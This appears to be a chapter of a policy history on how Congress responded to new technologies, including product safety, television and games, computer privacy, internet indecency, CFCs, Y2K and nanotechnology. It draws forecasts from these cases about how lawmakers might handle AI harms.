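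The same subcommittee took up television violence that year, and senators returned to it for four decades. Senator John Pastore asked for a scientific study, which the surgeon general published in 1972. It found tentative evidence that violent programs made some children more aggressive. In 1996 Congress required new television sets to contain a chip that lets parents block programs by rating. The law gave the industry a year to devise its own ratings before a government advisory committee would recommend some, and the networks did.

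In December 1993, Joseph Lieberman, another Connecticut Democrat, and Herbert Kohl of Wisconsin showed senators scenes from the video games *Mortal Kombat* and *Night Trap*. Lieberman then introduced a bill that would have created a federal body to set up ratings if the industry failed to do so within a year. Game companies founded their own ratings board in 1994, and the bill went no further.

In all three cases, companies acted mainly because they faced the threat of a law. Ratings are also a fairly small concession, because they keep the product on sale and leave it to parents to keep it from children.

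### Did the hearings run ahead of the evidence?

Critics of these hearings have good evidence. Wertham relied on stories from children he had treated and had no comparison group. Carol Tilley examined his papers and reported in 2012 that he had altered and combined cases. Youth violence in the United States fell sharply after the mid-1990s while video games spread. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, finding that the research did not show that the games caused aggression.

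Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader's 'Sack of Detroit'* (2021) also criticizes the consumer movement Nader inspired, describing activists and politicians "armed with shocking facts and moral indignation".

The evidence on Instagram was also weaker than it sounded at the hearing. Much of it came from surveys asking teenagers how the app made them feel, which cannot show how they would have felt without it. Cruz read out figures suggesting that 13 percent of Instagram's users in Britain and 6 percent in the United States blamed the app for their wish to die. In the *Wall Street Journal*'s original report, those percentages applied only to teenagers who had suicidal thoughts.

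Nader's testimony contains the best reply to demands for full proof. He argued that engineers can interrupt the events that lead to an injury before anyone fully understands what causes those events. Johnson admitted when he signed the 1966 acts that nobody knew whether faulty brakes, soft road shoulders or drunk drivers caused more accidents. A collapsible steering column helps whatever the cause of the crash. Demanding full proof also rewards a company that holds the data and refuses to share it, as Haugen said Facebook did.

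The reply works well for cars, where nobody doubted that people were dying and only the remedy was in dispute, but badly for comics, where the harm itself was doubtful. Social media falls between the two. Blumenthal's staff had opened an account posing as a teenager interested in extreme dieting, and Instagram recommended posts that glorified eating disorders. Haugen said Facebook's own staff had run a similar test with the same result. These tests are good evidence that the app shows some children dangerous material, and a reasonable basis for changing what it recommends. They can't settle the larger question of whether social media has made a generation more depressed.

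### Why a name or a hidden file persuades

Psychologists have measured part of what Truman noticed. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people a chance to donate to relieve hunger in Africa. Those who saw one girl's name, photograph and story gave about twice as much as those who read statistics. Adding the statistics to the girl's story reduced donations. A hearing gives lawmakers a further reason to respond to individuals, since they have to answer a bereaved parent in public but can ignore a table of statistics.

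Senators can easily judge whether a company hid what it knew, even if they cannot judge a dispute about adolescent psychology. The week before Haugen testified, Facebook's head of safety played down the findings, and Blackburn reminded her that the research was the company's own. Blumenthal, who had sued cigarette makers as Connecticut's attorney general, compared the files to those showing that tobacco companies knew their product caused cancer. Concealment also weakens the case for self-regulation, which depends on trust in the industry.

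The drawback of exposing misconduct is that it shifts attention from how serious a danger is to how the people responsible behaved. The General Motors scandal could have helped pass a bad car law as easily as a good one. A serious danger that a company openly admits may attract less anger than a smaller one it tried to hide.

People who warn of a harm that has no victims yet are therefore at a disadvantage. Haugen told the senators that Myanmar and Ethiopia were only "the opening chapters" of something worse, but they asked her little about what might follow. They were much more interested in Instagram Kids, a planned version for younger children that Facebook had paused before any child could use it. Senators could picture its victims because they had already heard about older victims. Lawmakers seem most willing to consider a future harm when it looks like the next stage of a present one.

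### AI's victims and insiders

If AI legislation follows the pattern of these cases, bills to protect children will advance furthest, because parents can testify about the harm and both parties can support the bills. When an insider warns of several dangers at once, lawmakers will probably focus on the one that already has victims, as they did with Haugen, even if the insider knows more about the others.

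Lawmakers considering catastrophic risks would need something to take the place of a victim's testimony, most likely a document. An AI company's records of its own safety tests could affect them as Facebook's research did, especially if the records showed that managers had released a model after their staff found it dangerous. Publishing alarming test results removes much of the scandal, so companies that do this could make a law less likely. If an exposure did lead to a law, the law would probably deal first with secrecy, by requiring companies to report what they find and protecting employees who speak up.

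Much of what chatbots produce is also speech, or close enough that companies can argue it is. For milder harms to children, lawmakers may again accept ratings, age checks and parental controls. Carmakers broke their promise on repairs, which is a reason to write such commitments into law from the start.

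## How new technology is fitted to existing law: computer records and the early internet

Lawmakers who face a new technology often begin with a law or legal idea they already have, and they tend to address harms outside it later. Carmakers and Facebook sold products to the public, so their critics in Congress could argue that the products were badly designed. In the summer of 1966, a House subcommittee was worried about a computer that did not exist yet and that the federal government would have owned. Members therefore talked about it much as they talked about wiretaps. The rules that Congress later wrote protected Americans' personal data from their government far more thoroughly than from companies.

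### The data center that nobody built

In 1965 a committee of economists under Richard Ruggles of Yale asked the government to set up a National Data Center. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013) reports that 20 federal agencies held more than 600 major sets of statistics on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and that researchers often could not find out what existed. The center would preserve the data and link them, so that an economist could match tax records with census answers. To be matched, each record had to carry a name or number identifying the person, so a file linked for statistics could also serve as a file on individuals.

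Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat, chaired a House subcommittee on the invasion of privacy. He had just investigated the personality tests that federal agencies gave to job applicants when he and two colleagues held nonlegislative hearings on the proposed national data center, from July 26 to 28, 1966. Gallagher said that "the computer neither forgives nor forgets", and Frank Horton of New York compared the change to the dawn of the nuclear age. *A Study of the Movement for a National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)* (Yorsz, 1976) reviews the testimony of all eight witnesses. Four criticized the plan, including the author Vance Packard and the Yale law professor Charles Reich, who feared that a bad reference in a central file would follow a person for life. Members asked no witness from outside the executive branch whether the center would improve federal statistics.

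The officials had not expected questions about privacy. Raymond Bowman, who oversaw statistical standards at the Bureau of the Budget, had to explain why neither of the two reports behind the plan discussed it. He said statisticians were so used to keeping answers secret that they had assumed privacy did not need discussing, and added, "I am very sorry." The Census Bureau had kept its secrets well, but Yorsz points out that members were thinking of the whole bureaucracy, including the tax service, whose record was terrible.

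Witnesses did mention private files. Packard spoke of credit agencies' records and moving companies' household inventories. Paul Baran, a computer expert at the Rand Corporation, warned that connecting separate computers could threaten privacy even without a central file. *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020), a blog post on the history of computer security, reprints his proposed safeguards. He wanted operators to scramble data in storage and on telephone lines, log every request, and have a person check any unusual burst of requests. He urged the industry to adopt these safeguards before "Big Brother" imposed them.

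Horton asked whether Congress could require a computer that gave out only statistics. Baran answered that this might be possible if designers knew every future question in advance, but that otherwise they had to keep the raw records. Horton concluded that any law would depend heavily on the state of the art.

Congress could stop the data center by refusing to pass a law for it. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee advised the government to postpone the center until engineers had worked out how to protect privacy, and the government dropped the idea.

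### Ervin's search for data banks

Files that agencies already kept were harder to deal with. In January 1970 a former Army intelligence officer, Christopher Pyle, revealed that the Army had been watching civilians and storing reports on them in computers. Sam Ervin, a North Carolina Democrat who chaired the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights, had already begun asking agencies what records they held. In a speech printed in the *Congressional Record* of September 8, 1970, he described such record-keeping as a danger to the First Amendment. He said that a protester could once march down Pennsylvania Avenue with a sign, go home and be forgotten by officials, but that a computer would now keep a record of him.

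Ervin held eleven days of hearings in February and March 1971, and witnesses repeatedly mentioned George Orwell. The law professor Arthur Miller told the senators that the country was at "1984 minus 13 and counting", according to a press report, *Surveillance of civilians* (1971). *Time* reported that the hearings produced no clear plan for legislation, though they dramatized the problem, as Ervin had hoped.

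Senator Sam Ervin's survey of federal data banks took four years. The Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights' *Federal Data Banks and Constitutional Rights* (1974) reported 858 data banks at 54 agencies, with more than a billion records on individuals. Some agencies never replied. The subcommittee learned from a memo sent in an unmarked envelope that a Secret Service program collected the names of people who made anti-government remarks.

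The subcommittee's jurisdiction helps explain its focus on federal agencies. The Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a panel on constitutional rights had much less reason to survey insurers. Lawmakers introduced 342 bills related to privacy between 1965 and 1972, by the subcommittee's count, but only two became major laws, one limiting wiretaps and the other covering credit reports.

### How the privacy bill lost the companies

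Ervin and three other senators proposed a much broader law in 1974. Its principles came largely from a 1973 report to HEW, the federal health and welfare department, which recommended a code of fair practice for every automated system of personal data, public or private. The code would ban secret systems, let people see and correct their records, and require organizations to get people's consent before using their information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for.

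The bill S. 3418 changed twice before it became the Privacy Act. *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974), from the Senate Committee on Government Operations, explains the first round of changes.

| | Bill as introduced | Bill as the committee reported it, September 1974 | Privacy Act, December 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files covered | Those of all governments and private organizations | Federal agencies' files, and some that others kept with federal money | Federal agencies' files |
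| Oversight body | A federal privacy board | A privacy commission of five members | A temporary study commission |
| Its powers | To investigate, and to order violators to stop | To investigate and report, but not to give orders | To study and recommend |

The committee heard warnings about companies. The American Civil Liberties Union told it that the five largest credit-reporting companies kept files on 54 million people, and that a bureau in Connecticut supplied life insurers with medical information on 13 million. Miller had testified in 1971 that companies exchanged such files with one another and with the police.

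Business groups answered that compliance would cost too much, that the law on credit reports already bound them, and that Congress had no hearing record to justify the bill's reach. Elliot Richardson, who as HEW secretary had set up the committee that wrote the 1973 report, supported privacy legislation but agreed with them about the record. The committee considering the bill gave the same reason for its retreat, saying it lacked the time and investigators to develop a full record on the private sector.

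In the earlier hearings, Congress had spent eight years collecting evidence against federal agencies. The imbalance in that evidence became an argument for leaving companies alone, an effect on the law that nobody seems to have intended. Almost every witness in 1974 also cited Watergate, a scandal about the abuse of government power.

There were also serious practical reasons for the retreat. Alan Westin, a leading privacy scholar, opposed full coverage because it would mean registering tens or hundreds of thousands of files of every kind. He proposed that a national commission examine private systems first. But he also warned against delay, because organizations would build large systems that would be very costly to change later.

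Congress dropped the permanent commission, which President Ford had opposed, at the end of the year. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974*, Congress passed the law "in great haste" in the last week of its term. The temporary body that replaced the permanent commission, the Privacy Protection Study Commission, soon had trouble paying for its work. In August 1976 it asked the White House budget office to support a bill that would let it use $250,000 that Congress had already given it (Privacy Protection Study Commission, 1976). Its final report the next year made more than 150 recommendations, many of them about companies. The main law that followed, in 1978, limited what federal officials could learn from a person's bank but did little to restrict what the bank could do with the information.

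### Why credit bureaus got rules

Four years before the Privacy Act, Congress did regulate one kind of company that kept files on people, the credit bureaus, which collect information on whether people pay their debts and sell it to lenders. Gallagher held hearings on them in 1968, but his committee oversaw government operations, and the banking committees wrote the law on lending. That same year, the banking committees produced the Consumer Credit Protection Act, which made lenders state the cost of a loan. The Fair Credit Reporting Act became a new title of that statute on October 26, 1970. EBSCO's *Congress Passes the Fair Credit Reporting Act* names Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, a member of the Senate banking committee, as a key figure.

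The act lets a credit bureau release a report only to lenders, employers and others with what the Federal Trade Commission calls a "permissible purpose". A person who loses a loan or job because of a report has the right to be told so, to learn what is in the file and to dispute mistakes.

Everyone on a banking committee understood that a family could lose its mortgage because of a clerk's error. This was a familiar economic harm, and the senators could correct it without settling what privacy meant, but they needed a regulator. The Federal Reserve (1970), commenting on a House bill that would have had it write the regulations, noted that it had "virtually no contact with the reporting agencies". Congress gave most of the enforcement to the FTC.

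Congress continued to pass privacy laws for one kind of record at a time. It covered student records in 1974, cable subscribers' records in 1984, and video rental records in 1988, after a newspaper published a list of films that the Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork had rented. A company that collected information for a purpose no statute covered remained mostly free to use it.

Holt (2022), in *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, argues that fear of a central government file "blinded legislators" to the danger of leaving data with companies. Companies did become the main keepers of Americans' personal data, but legislators had seen the danger. Gallagher investigated credit bureaus two years after he investigated the data center, and Ervin's first bill covered every company in the country. Legislators put the issue off for study and never returned to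 it with the same energy.

### Indecency on the internet

By the mid-1990s the internet had enthusiasts in Washington. Leach's 2026 study of AI hearings cites the historian Fred Turner's finding that a utopian, libertarian view of the internet had reached Congress by the end of the decade. Yet the first major law on what people could post online was a criminal law that relied on rules for older media.

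In June 1995 Senator James Exon of Nebraska offered an amendment to a telecommunications bill that would punish people who made indecent material available to children online. He brought a binder of pornographic pictures from the internet to the Senate floor for colleagues to look through. The Senate approved his amendment 84–16 without having held a hearing on it.

On July 24, Charles Grassley of Iowa led a one-day Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on "cyberporn" and children. Patrick Leahy of Vermont complained there that the Senate had legislated on the internet and "never once had a hearing". This hearing followed a vote for prison terms, whereas earlier hearings on comics and video games had mostly ended in promises from the industry.

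The evidence was also poor. Grassley had cited a student's study, which Time put on its cover, to claim that 83.5 percent of the pictures on certain internet discussion groups were pornographic. Critics soon showed that most of the study's material came from private adult bulletin boards that people dialed into directly. Time later acknowledged that pornographic pictures made up less than 0.5 percent of messages on the internet.

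The Communications Decency Act became law in February 1996 as part of a telecommunications statute. The act made it a crime to send a minor an "indecent" message, or to display "patently offensive" sexual material where a minor could see it. The second phrase came from the standard that federal regulators applied to radio and television. In 1978 the Supreme Court had let those regulators act against a radio station for broadcasting a comedian's profanity in the afternoon.

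In June 1997, in *Reno v. ACLU*, the Court struck down both bans on indecent material and left only the ban on obscenity, which the Constitution does not protect. Congress had borrowed the indecency rule from broadcasting, but the justices found that its justification did not apply to the internet. Radio stations share a limited number of frequencies, and a listener can come across a program without warning. The internet had no such limit, and users rarely came across indecent material by accident.

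Another part of the same law, Section 230, survived and mattered far more. It provides that a website is not the publisher of what its users post. Congress was responding to a New York court that had treated an online service much like a newspaper, responsible for every message because it removed some of them. Congress chose to exempt the internet from this old legal category. The House adopted the provision 420–4, and it drew far less public attention than the fight over indecency.

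### Thirty minutes to disable the internet

On May 19, 1998, seven members of L0pht, a Boston-area hacker group, testified to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee under their online nicknames. One of them, Mudge, said that any of the seven could make the internet unusable nationwide within 30 minutes by disrupting the connections between major carriers. The claim was plausible, since a faulty router at one small provider had disrupted traffic across much of the network a year earlier.

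L0pht described a nearly catastrophic risk, and the senators received the group politely. But no law followed requiring carriers or software companies in general to fix the weaknesses. The committee, successor to the one that had handled Ervin's privacy bill, oversaw the management of the federal government. It had called the hearing to examine weak security in the government's own computers. In 2000 Congress required federal agencies to assess and test the security of their systems, but again left companies out.

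Existing law also made it easy to blame the attacker. Breaking into computers had been a federal crime since the 1980s, so a lawmaker could regard an attack on the internet as a matter for prosecutors. Prosecuting attackers does not require the makers of a fragile network to strengthen it. L0pht also could not bring anyone to the hearing who had been harmed by such an attack.

### Privacy as a matter of personal control

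Two decades later, senators returned to the files that companies keep, this time because of social media and online advertising. The law professor Ari Waldman studied the industry witnesses' testimony. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes his finding that at more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020, executives described privacy as individual control "every time". On this view, a company respects privacy if it tells people what it collects and lets them choose. Waldman objects that this definition is so narrow that a company can sincerely endorse it and change very little.

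The witness lists partly support him. In September 2018 the committee heard from AT&T, Amazon, Apple, Charter, Google and Twitter. The digital rights group EFF (2018) complained that nobody spoke for consumers and noted that all six companies wanted a federal law that would override California's new privacy act. The committee's chairman promised more varied panels. The following May, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2019), his successor heard from Ireland's data protection commissioner, the American Civil Liberties Union and two other groups outside the industry. Yet the idea of control persisted. The committee's hearing that December was meant to discuss giving consumers more "choice, and control", according to McDermott+'s *Examining Legislative Proposals to Protect Consumer Privacy Data* (2019).

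This language was in use before companies adopted it. The HEW report of 1973 had linked privacy to a person's control over the uses of information about him, and Ervin's subcommittee defined it in much the same way. But the senators of 1974 thought control was not enough. The Senate Committee on Government Operations wrote that Congress would be shirking its duty if it left a citizen "armed only with a power to inspect his file", so it also limited what agencies could collect. The industry's version kept the individual's choices but mostly left out the limits.

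Waldman's count covers what executives said, so it can't establish that their words stopped a law. Members also disagreed about preemption and about whether people should be able to sue companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2023) counted 31 congressional hearings on consumer privacy in five years, after which Congress still had no comprehensive privacy law.

### Fault or sensible economy?

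In a well-known 1996 defense of existing legal categories, the federal judge Frank Easterbrook said that a course on "the law of the horse" would teach students little, because horses raise ordinary questions about sales, injuries and licenses. He thought the same was true of computers. Lawyers who predict a technology's future are usually wrong, he said, so they should make general rules clear and let people adapt. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig replied that the internet was different in at least one respect, because its software controls what people can do there, as a law would, and can be changed. Legislators who ignore the software's design, he argued, let the companies that write it make the rules.

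Easterbrook's argument fits credit reports well. The banking committees had a statute to amend and knew how being refused credit harmed borrowers. A law on all computer files would have needed definitions that nobody had in 1970. Horton's exchange with Baran suggests that a technical standard would soon have become outdated, whereas the credit law is still in force half a century later.

His argument works less well when the old category covers only part of the harm. The category of government surveillance did cover part of it, since the Army had spied on protesters, but Congress left the rest to a temporary commission with no power to act. The Communications Decency Act failed for a different reason. Congress adopted a broadcasting rule without asking whether the facts behind it held online.

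Lawmakers can therefore reasonably start with old categories, but they go wrong when they treat the part of a technology that fits as the whole subject. The harm is hard to see at first because a law has passed and attention moves on. Westin had described that harm in 1974. By the time lawmakers come back, companies have built businesses around what the law left out.

### Which AI harms already have a category

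If lawmakers treat AI as they treated computers, they will act soonest on harms they can address by adding a clause to an existing law. Fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and a bank that uses a biased program to reject applicants is still making a lending decision. Lawmakers may also apply the law on defective products to chatbots. These legal categories favor action on familiar economic harms and harm to children.

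Rules for the government's own use of AI will probably also be easier to adopt than rules for companies, as happened with privacy and computer security. Rules for government use would matter less than the Privacy Act did, because private companies develop the most capable models and most people who use them are not dealing with a federal agency.

Existing law would probably cover some catastrophic AI risks but not others. Help with making a biological weapon fits laws on weapons and terrorism, and an attack on the power grid fits laws on critical infrastructure, but loss of human control over an AI system doesn't fit any existing body of law. Congress would probably assign that risk to a study commission, or require companies to report on it, before anyone gets the power to stop a model's release.

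Companies will probably offer notices and settings for AI, as they did for data. Giving people a choice is a reasonable remedy when the person choosing also bears the risk, but it doesn't protect someone harmed by an accident involving an AI system they never used.

This forecast would be wrong if Congress passed a law that covered frontier AI developers as such and gave a permanent regulator the power to issue orders. Ervin's first bill in 1974 would have done both for personal data, but both features were dropped before the year ended.

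## When lawmakers act on harms that have not yet happened: ozone, the year 2000 bug and nanotechnology

In December 1974, a House subcommittee held two days of hearings on spray cans. Two chemists had predicted that the gases in them would thin the ozone layer and cause skin cancer in the decades ahead. Nobody had measured any loss of ozone, and no victim could testify. Lawmakers later had to judge two more such forecasts, one about computers failing at the start of the year 2000 and one about the dangers of nanotechnology. They gave a regulator power to control the gases, spent billions repairing the government's computers, and ordered studies of nanotechnology.

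### From spray can to skin cancer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers liked them because they don't burn, smell or react with whatever else is in the can. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out in the journal *Nature* what that stability implied. Nothing near the ground breaks the gas down, so it drifts up for years until it reaches the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits a chlorine atom off the molecule, and two reactions follow:

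Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine turns ozone (O₃) into ordinary oxygen and is left unchanged, so it can react again. Resources' *Aerosol sprays* estimates that each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs nearly all of the sun's most harmful ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer.

By mid-1975 scientists had confirmed most of these steps. Schulz (1975), in *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, lists two that they had seen only in the laboratory: the release of chlorine in the stratosphere and the loss of ozone. The loss was too small to detect, because the best estimate was that past releases had removed 0.5 percent of the ozone, while the natural level varied by as much as 5 percent.

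Paul Rogers, who would hold hearings on gene splicing in 1977, chaired the first hearings on ozone. Their record, the House Subcommittee on Public Health and Environment's *Fluorocarbons--impact on health and environment* (1974), covers two bills. Longer hearings followed the next year, recorded in the House Science and Technology Committee's *Inadvertent modification of upper atmosphere* (1975) and the Senate Aeronautical and Space Sciences Committee's *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (1975).

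DuPont, the largest producer, told Rogers's subcommittee that the theory was speculative and promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a threat to health. It repeated the promise in a newspaper advertisement in June 1975. According to *Du Pont*, a campaign group's hostile account, the company's chairman was calling the theory "a science fiction tale" within weeks. The industry wanted the government to presume CFCs innocent until proven guilty. Rowland replied that the industry's belief that releasing the gas was safe was also a hypothesis, and that it had no data to support it.

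A task force from 13 federal agencies considered whether to act before anyone could measure the damage. By Schulz's account, it gave four reasons for doing so. Public concern is a poor guide to the risk, because people rarely worry about a harm that has not appeared. The people who benefit from a product may not be the ones it harms. The effect may already be large by the time scientists can measure it, and it will continue for years after releases stop. The task force concluded that once a theory was well founded, officials should treat future effects "as if they were occurring today". It then recommended waiting for a review by the National Academy of Sciences. Schulz thought this was inconsistent with the task force's reasoning and probably a compromise among the agencies.

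The academy's report, in September 1976, confirmed the theory and advised against hurrying. At the 1973 rate of release, its committee expected an eventual ozone loss of 2 to 20 percent, most likely about 7, with half of that in the first 50 years. Halving CFC use in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the ozone level by at most a sixth of one percent. The delay might cause fewer than five deaths a year, more than a century later.

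Federal agencies began announcing restrictions within a month anyway. In *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, Train (1976), then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), stressed that the academy had confirmed the link between the gases and skin cancer. He had good grounds for acting, though the experts had not told him to act quickly.

Cheap substitutes made it easier to ignore the advice to wait. Other propellants cost less, though they were flammable, and mechanical pumps needed no propellant. The wax maker SC Johnson dropped CFCs in June 1975, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in spray cans that month, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that releases from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in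 1977, before any federal rule took effect.

### What the 1977 law added

The Clean Air Act Amendments, signed in August 1977, told the EPA to control any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere" in a way that would endanger health. This wording settled a legal dispute over whether the EPA could act on a sound prediction of harm. In a case that Schulz discusses, a panel of federal judges had struck down the EPA's limits on lead in gasoline, saying that the best proof of potential harm was harm that had already occurred. The full court reversed the panel in 1976, and Congress then wrote the looser standard into the clean air law.

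Three agencies issued the aerosol ban in March 1978 under older statutes and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, not that law. The ban exempted essential uses such as some medical sprays. According to the Federal Register (1993), it cut CFC use in American aerosols by about 95 percent and total American CFC consumption by nearly half.

The 1977 power mattered for the other half, which went into refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and solvents. The EPA said in 1980 that it was considering limits on those uses, and manufacturers organized to oppose them. By 1984 the academy had lowered its forecast to a loss of 2 to 4 percent, and the EPA had issued no rule. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. None of the forecasts had included this hole, because the models left out the ice clouds on whose surfaces much of the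 chemistry took place. The EPA first used its 1977 power in 1988, to carry out an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. That February, three senators reminded DuPont of its promise. The company refused in early March, but later that month, after a NASA-led panel found that ozone was falling outside Antarctica too, it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The forecast given to Congress in 1974 was right about the cause but badly underestimated how fast the worst damage would come. Some lawmakers still doubted it afterward. AIP's *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995) describes a September 1995 House hearing on two bills to delay or cancel the phaseout of CFC production. Three weeks later, Rowland and Molina shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

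### Two missing digits

The year 2000 bug arose because programmers in the 1960s saved scarce memory by storing a year as two digits. To find a person's age, a program subtracted the year of birth from the current year. For a woman born in 1930, it would get 69 in 1999 (99 minus 30) but minus 30 in 2000 (00 minus 30), and it might then refuse to pay her pension. The fault caused mistakes even before 2000. When a Defense Department supply agency wrote a three-year contract starting in January 1997, its computer read the final date as 1900 and produced a notice that the work was 97 years late.

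Stephen Horn, a California Republican, held the first House oversight hearing on the bug in April 1996. His subcommittee dealt with the management of government, like the one that had questioned the national data center 30 years earlier, so it examined federal agencies first. The House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's *The Year 2000 Problem* (1998) recounts that Horn and the subcommittee's senior Democrat sent 24 agencies 13 questions, and that only nine reported having a plan.

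In July Horn graded the agencies, giving four an A, ten a D and four an F. Route Fifty's *4 agencies earn A's on 2000 report card* (1996) quotes Horn, a former university professor, as saying that if this were a college class, "you would say there are a lot of dum-dums". He kept issuing the report cards for three years. The government as a whole got an F in June 1998 (Government Executive, 1998) and a B-minus a year later (Nextgov, *Agency Y2K Grades*, 1999).

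Agencies improved faster than Horn's committee had projected. In August 1998 they had fixed half of their most important systems, and the committee calculated that at this pace they would reach 66 percent by the following March. They reached 79 percent by February and 94 percent by June. Horn doesn't deserve all the credit, because President Clinton had appointed a full-time coordinator in early 1998 and the deadline was getting closer. But oversight is unusually well suited to a harm like this one, where outsiders can count the repairs and grade them every three months.

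Other witnesses were more alarming. The committee estimated that there might be 25 billion microchips in the world, in devices from elevators to oil rigs, and that 2 to 5 percent of them had the fault. When Chrysler turned the clocks forward at one of its plants, the security system locked everyone in. Ann Coffou, a consultant, told Horn that buyers should assume a chip was faulty until proven otherwise. The CFC industry had asked for the opposite presumption.

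### Two laws about lawsuits

Vito Peraino, a lawyer, told a 1997 hearing that the year 2000 bug was "a litigation catastrophe waiting to happen". The Senate took up this worry along with the others. In April 1998 it voted unanimously to create a special committee under Robert Bennett of Utah. The committee held 35 hearings but could not write bills, so its members introduced bills as individual senators.

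The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 protected companies from lawsuits over honest mistakes in what they told others about the bug. Horn's committee supported it that month but wrote that it would be "counterproductive to relieve companies of liability for building bad products". Congress partly relieved companies of that liability in the Y2K Act of July 1999, which made most people who wanted to sue over a failure give notice and wait up to 90 days for a repair, and limited punitive damages against small firms.

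Neither law required private companies to fix anything. Congress voted $3.35 billion in emergency money for federal agencies, but its laws for everyone else dealt with the cost of being sued. The committee that heard about a possible reactor disaster in 1957 had also responded with a liability law. Congress had better reasons not to regulate this time. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) explains that there was no time to set up new regulation. Companies also had their own strong reasons to repair their systems, since each owned the computers that would fail.

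### Did the money prevent a disaster?

On January 1, 2000, some credit card companies billed customers twice, some Medicare payments came late, and a spy satellite system worked poorly, but nothing collapsed. The United States had spent about $100 billion to prepare, and Bennett's committee judged the expense necessary.

John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had mocked the scare in newspaper columns in 1999, disagreed. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money was wasted, and that most organizations should have waited and repaired whatever broke. His best evidence is Italy, where the body in charge of the problem first met in February 1999. A British task force advised travelers to stay away for five weeks around New Year, but Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small American firms that had done little to prepare.

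Bennett's committee answered that other countries had done more work in the last two months of 1999 than anyone noticed, using tools and experience from the United States. It added that some had turned their clocks back. Quiggin replied that if copying others worked so well, Australia should have done it too.

Experts greatly overestimated how many embedded microchips would fail. In late 1998 and early 1999 they expected 2 to 3 percent to fail, but testing in the last months of 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001 percent. If there were 25 billion chips, expected failures fell from at least 500 million to 250,000.

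The older, larger computers are a different matter. Martyn Thomas led year 2000 work at the consulting firm Deloitte, so he had a stake in the answer, but his examples are specific. According to his paper *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), some personal computers would have reset themselves to 1994 and could not be corrected without new parts. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date faults in about three. Kraft considered all the controllers critical, because an oven that undercooks food is dangerous. The finding supports Thomas, because the faults were real, but also Quiggin, because Kraft had to check hundreds of devices to find them.

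Quiggin also argued that no critical system would fail later, even if everyone stopped work, because none had failed in 1999, when many organizations were already handling dates in 2000. That inference is weak for large organizations, because many had already made their repairs by then. It seems that repairing payroll, benefit and banking systems was worthwhile, but checking every fax machine was not. Nobody can say how much of the $100 billion went to each, because no government seriously evaluated the work.

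Quiggin's explanation for the overspending is more convincing than his estimate of the waste. Managers who spent too much on repairs ran almost no risk, since a quiet New Year would look like success, but a manager who waited and had a breakdown would be sued before a jury that had been reading about the bug for two years. Congress limited such lawsuits in July 1999, after most large organizations had planned their repairs.

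### Tiny particles and tiny machines

In April 2003 the House Science Committee heard about three dangers of nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices a few billionths of a meter across. The hearing was on a bill to fund research, with up to $350 million for the National Science Foundation alone (House Science Committee, *Hearing on H.R. 766*, 2003). The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, supported the bill and wanted to hear about the risks.

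The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, who led the Foresight Institute, raised the danger of machines that copy themselves, which the engineer Eric Drexler had described in a 1986 book. If a machine could copy itself from its surroundings every 1,000 seconds, the number would double 36 times in ten hours, to more than 68 billion. An escaped machine might consume everything around it. Kurzweil and Peterson took the possibility seriously but still wanted the research to go ahead.

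Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, warned of a more ordinary danger. Very small particles can enter cells that larger pieces of the same substance cannot, and nobody knew what most of them did there. The Lifeboat Foundation quotes her as saying that "ignorance of the long-term costs of nanotechnology could cripple the field". The political theorist Langdon Winner asked who would make the decisions about nanotechnology. He thought people with doubts about a technology always spoke later than its promoters, and according to Semiconductor Digest, he wondered whether much of the money would be "badly wasted".

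President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in December 2003. It authorized about $3.7 billion over four years and dealt with all three dangers without regulating any of them.

- For self-replicating machines, it ordered a one-time study of responsible development by the National Research Council, the academy's research arm. A second study would ask whether "molecular self-assembly" could work as a way of manufacturing. The House had voted for a broader question about building things molecule by molecule, the idea Drexler's supporters wanted examined.
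- For toxicity, it set up research on environmental and other social concerns. Companies did not have to test their particles.
- For public control, it called for citizens' panels and similar events to gather opinions. The panels could not stop or redirect any research.

Mike Honda of California, who sponsored the bill with Boehlert, had wanted experts "whose sole responsibility is to deal with unintended consequences", as InternetNews' *House Panel Hears Nanotechnology Concerns* reports. The act created a general advisory panel, and the White House gave the panel's job to its existing council of science advisers.

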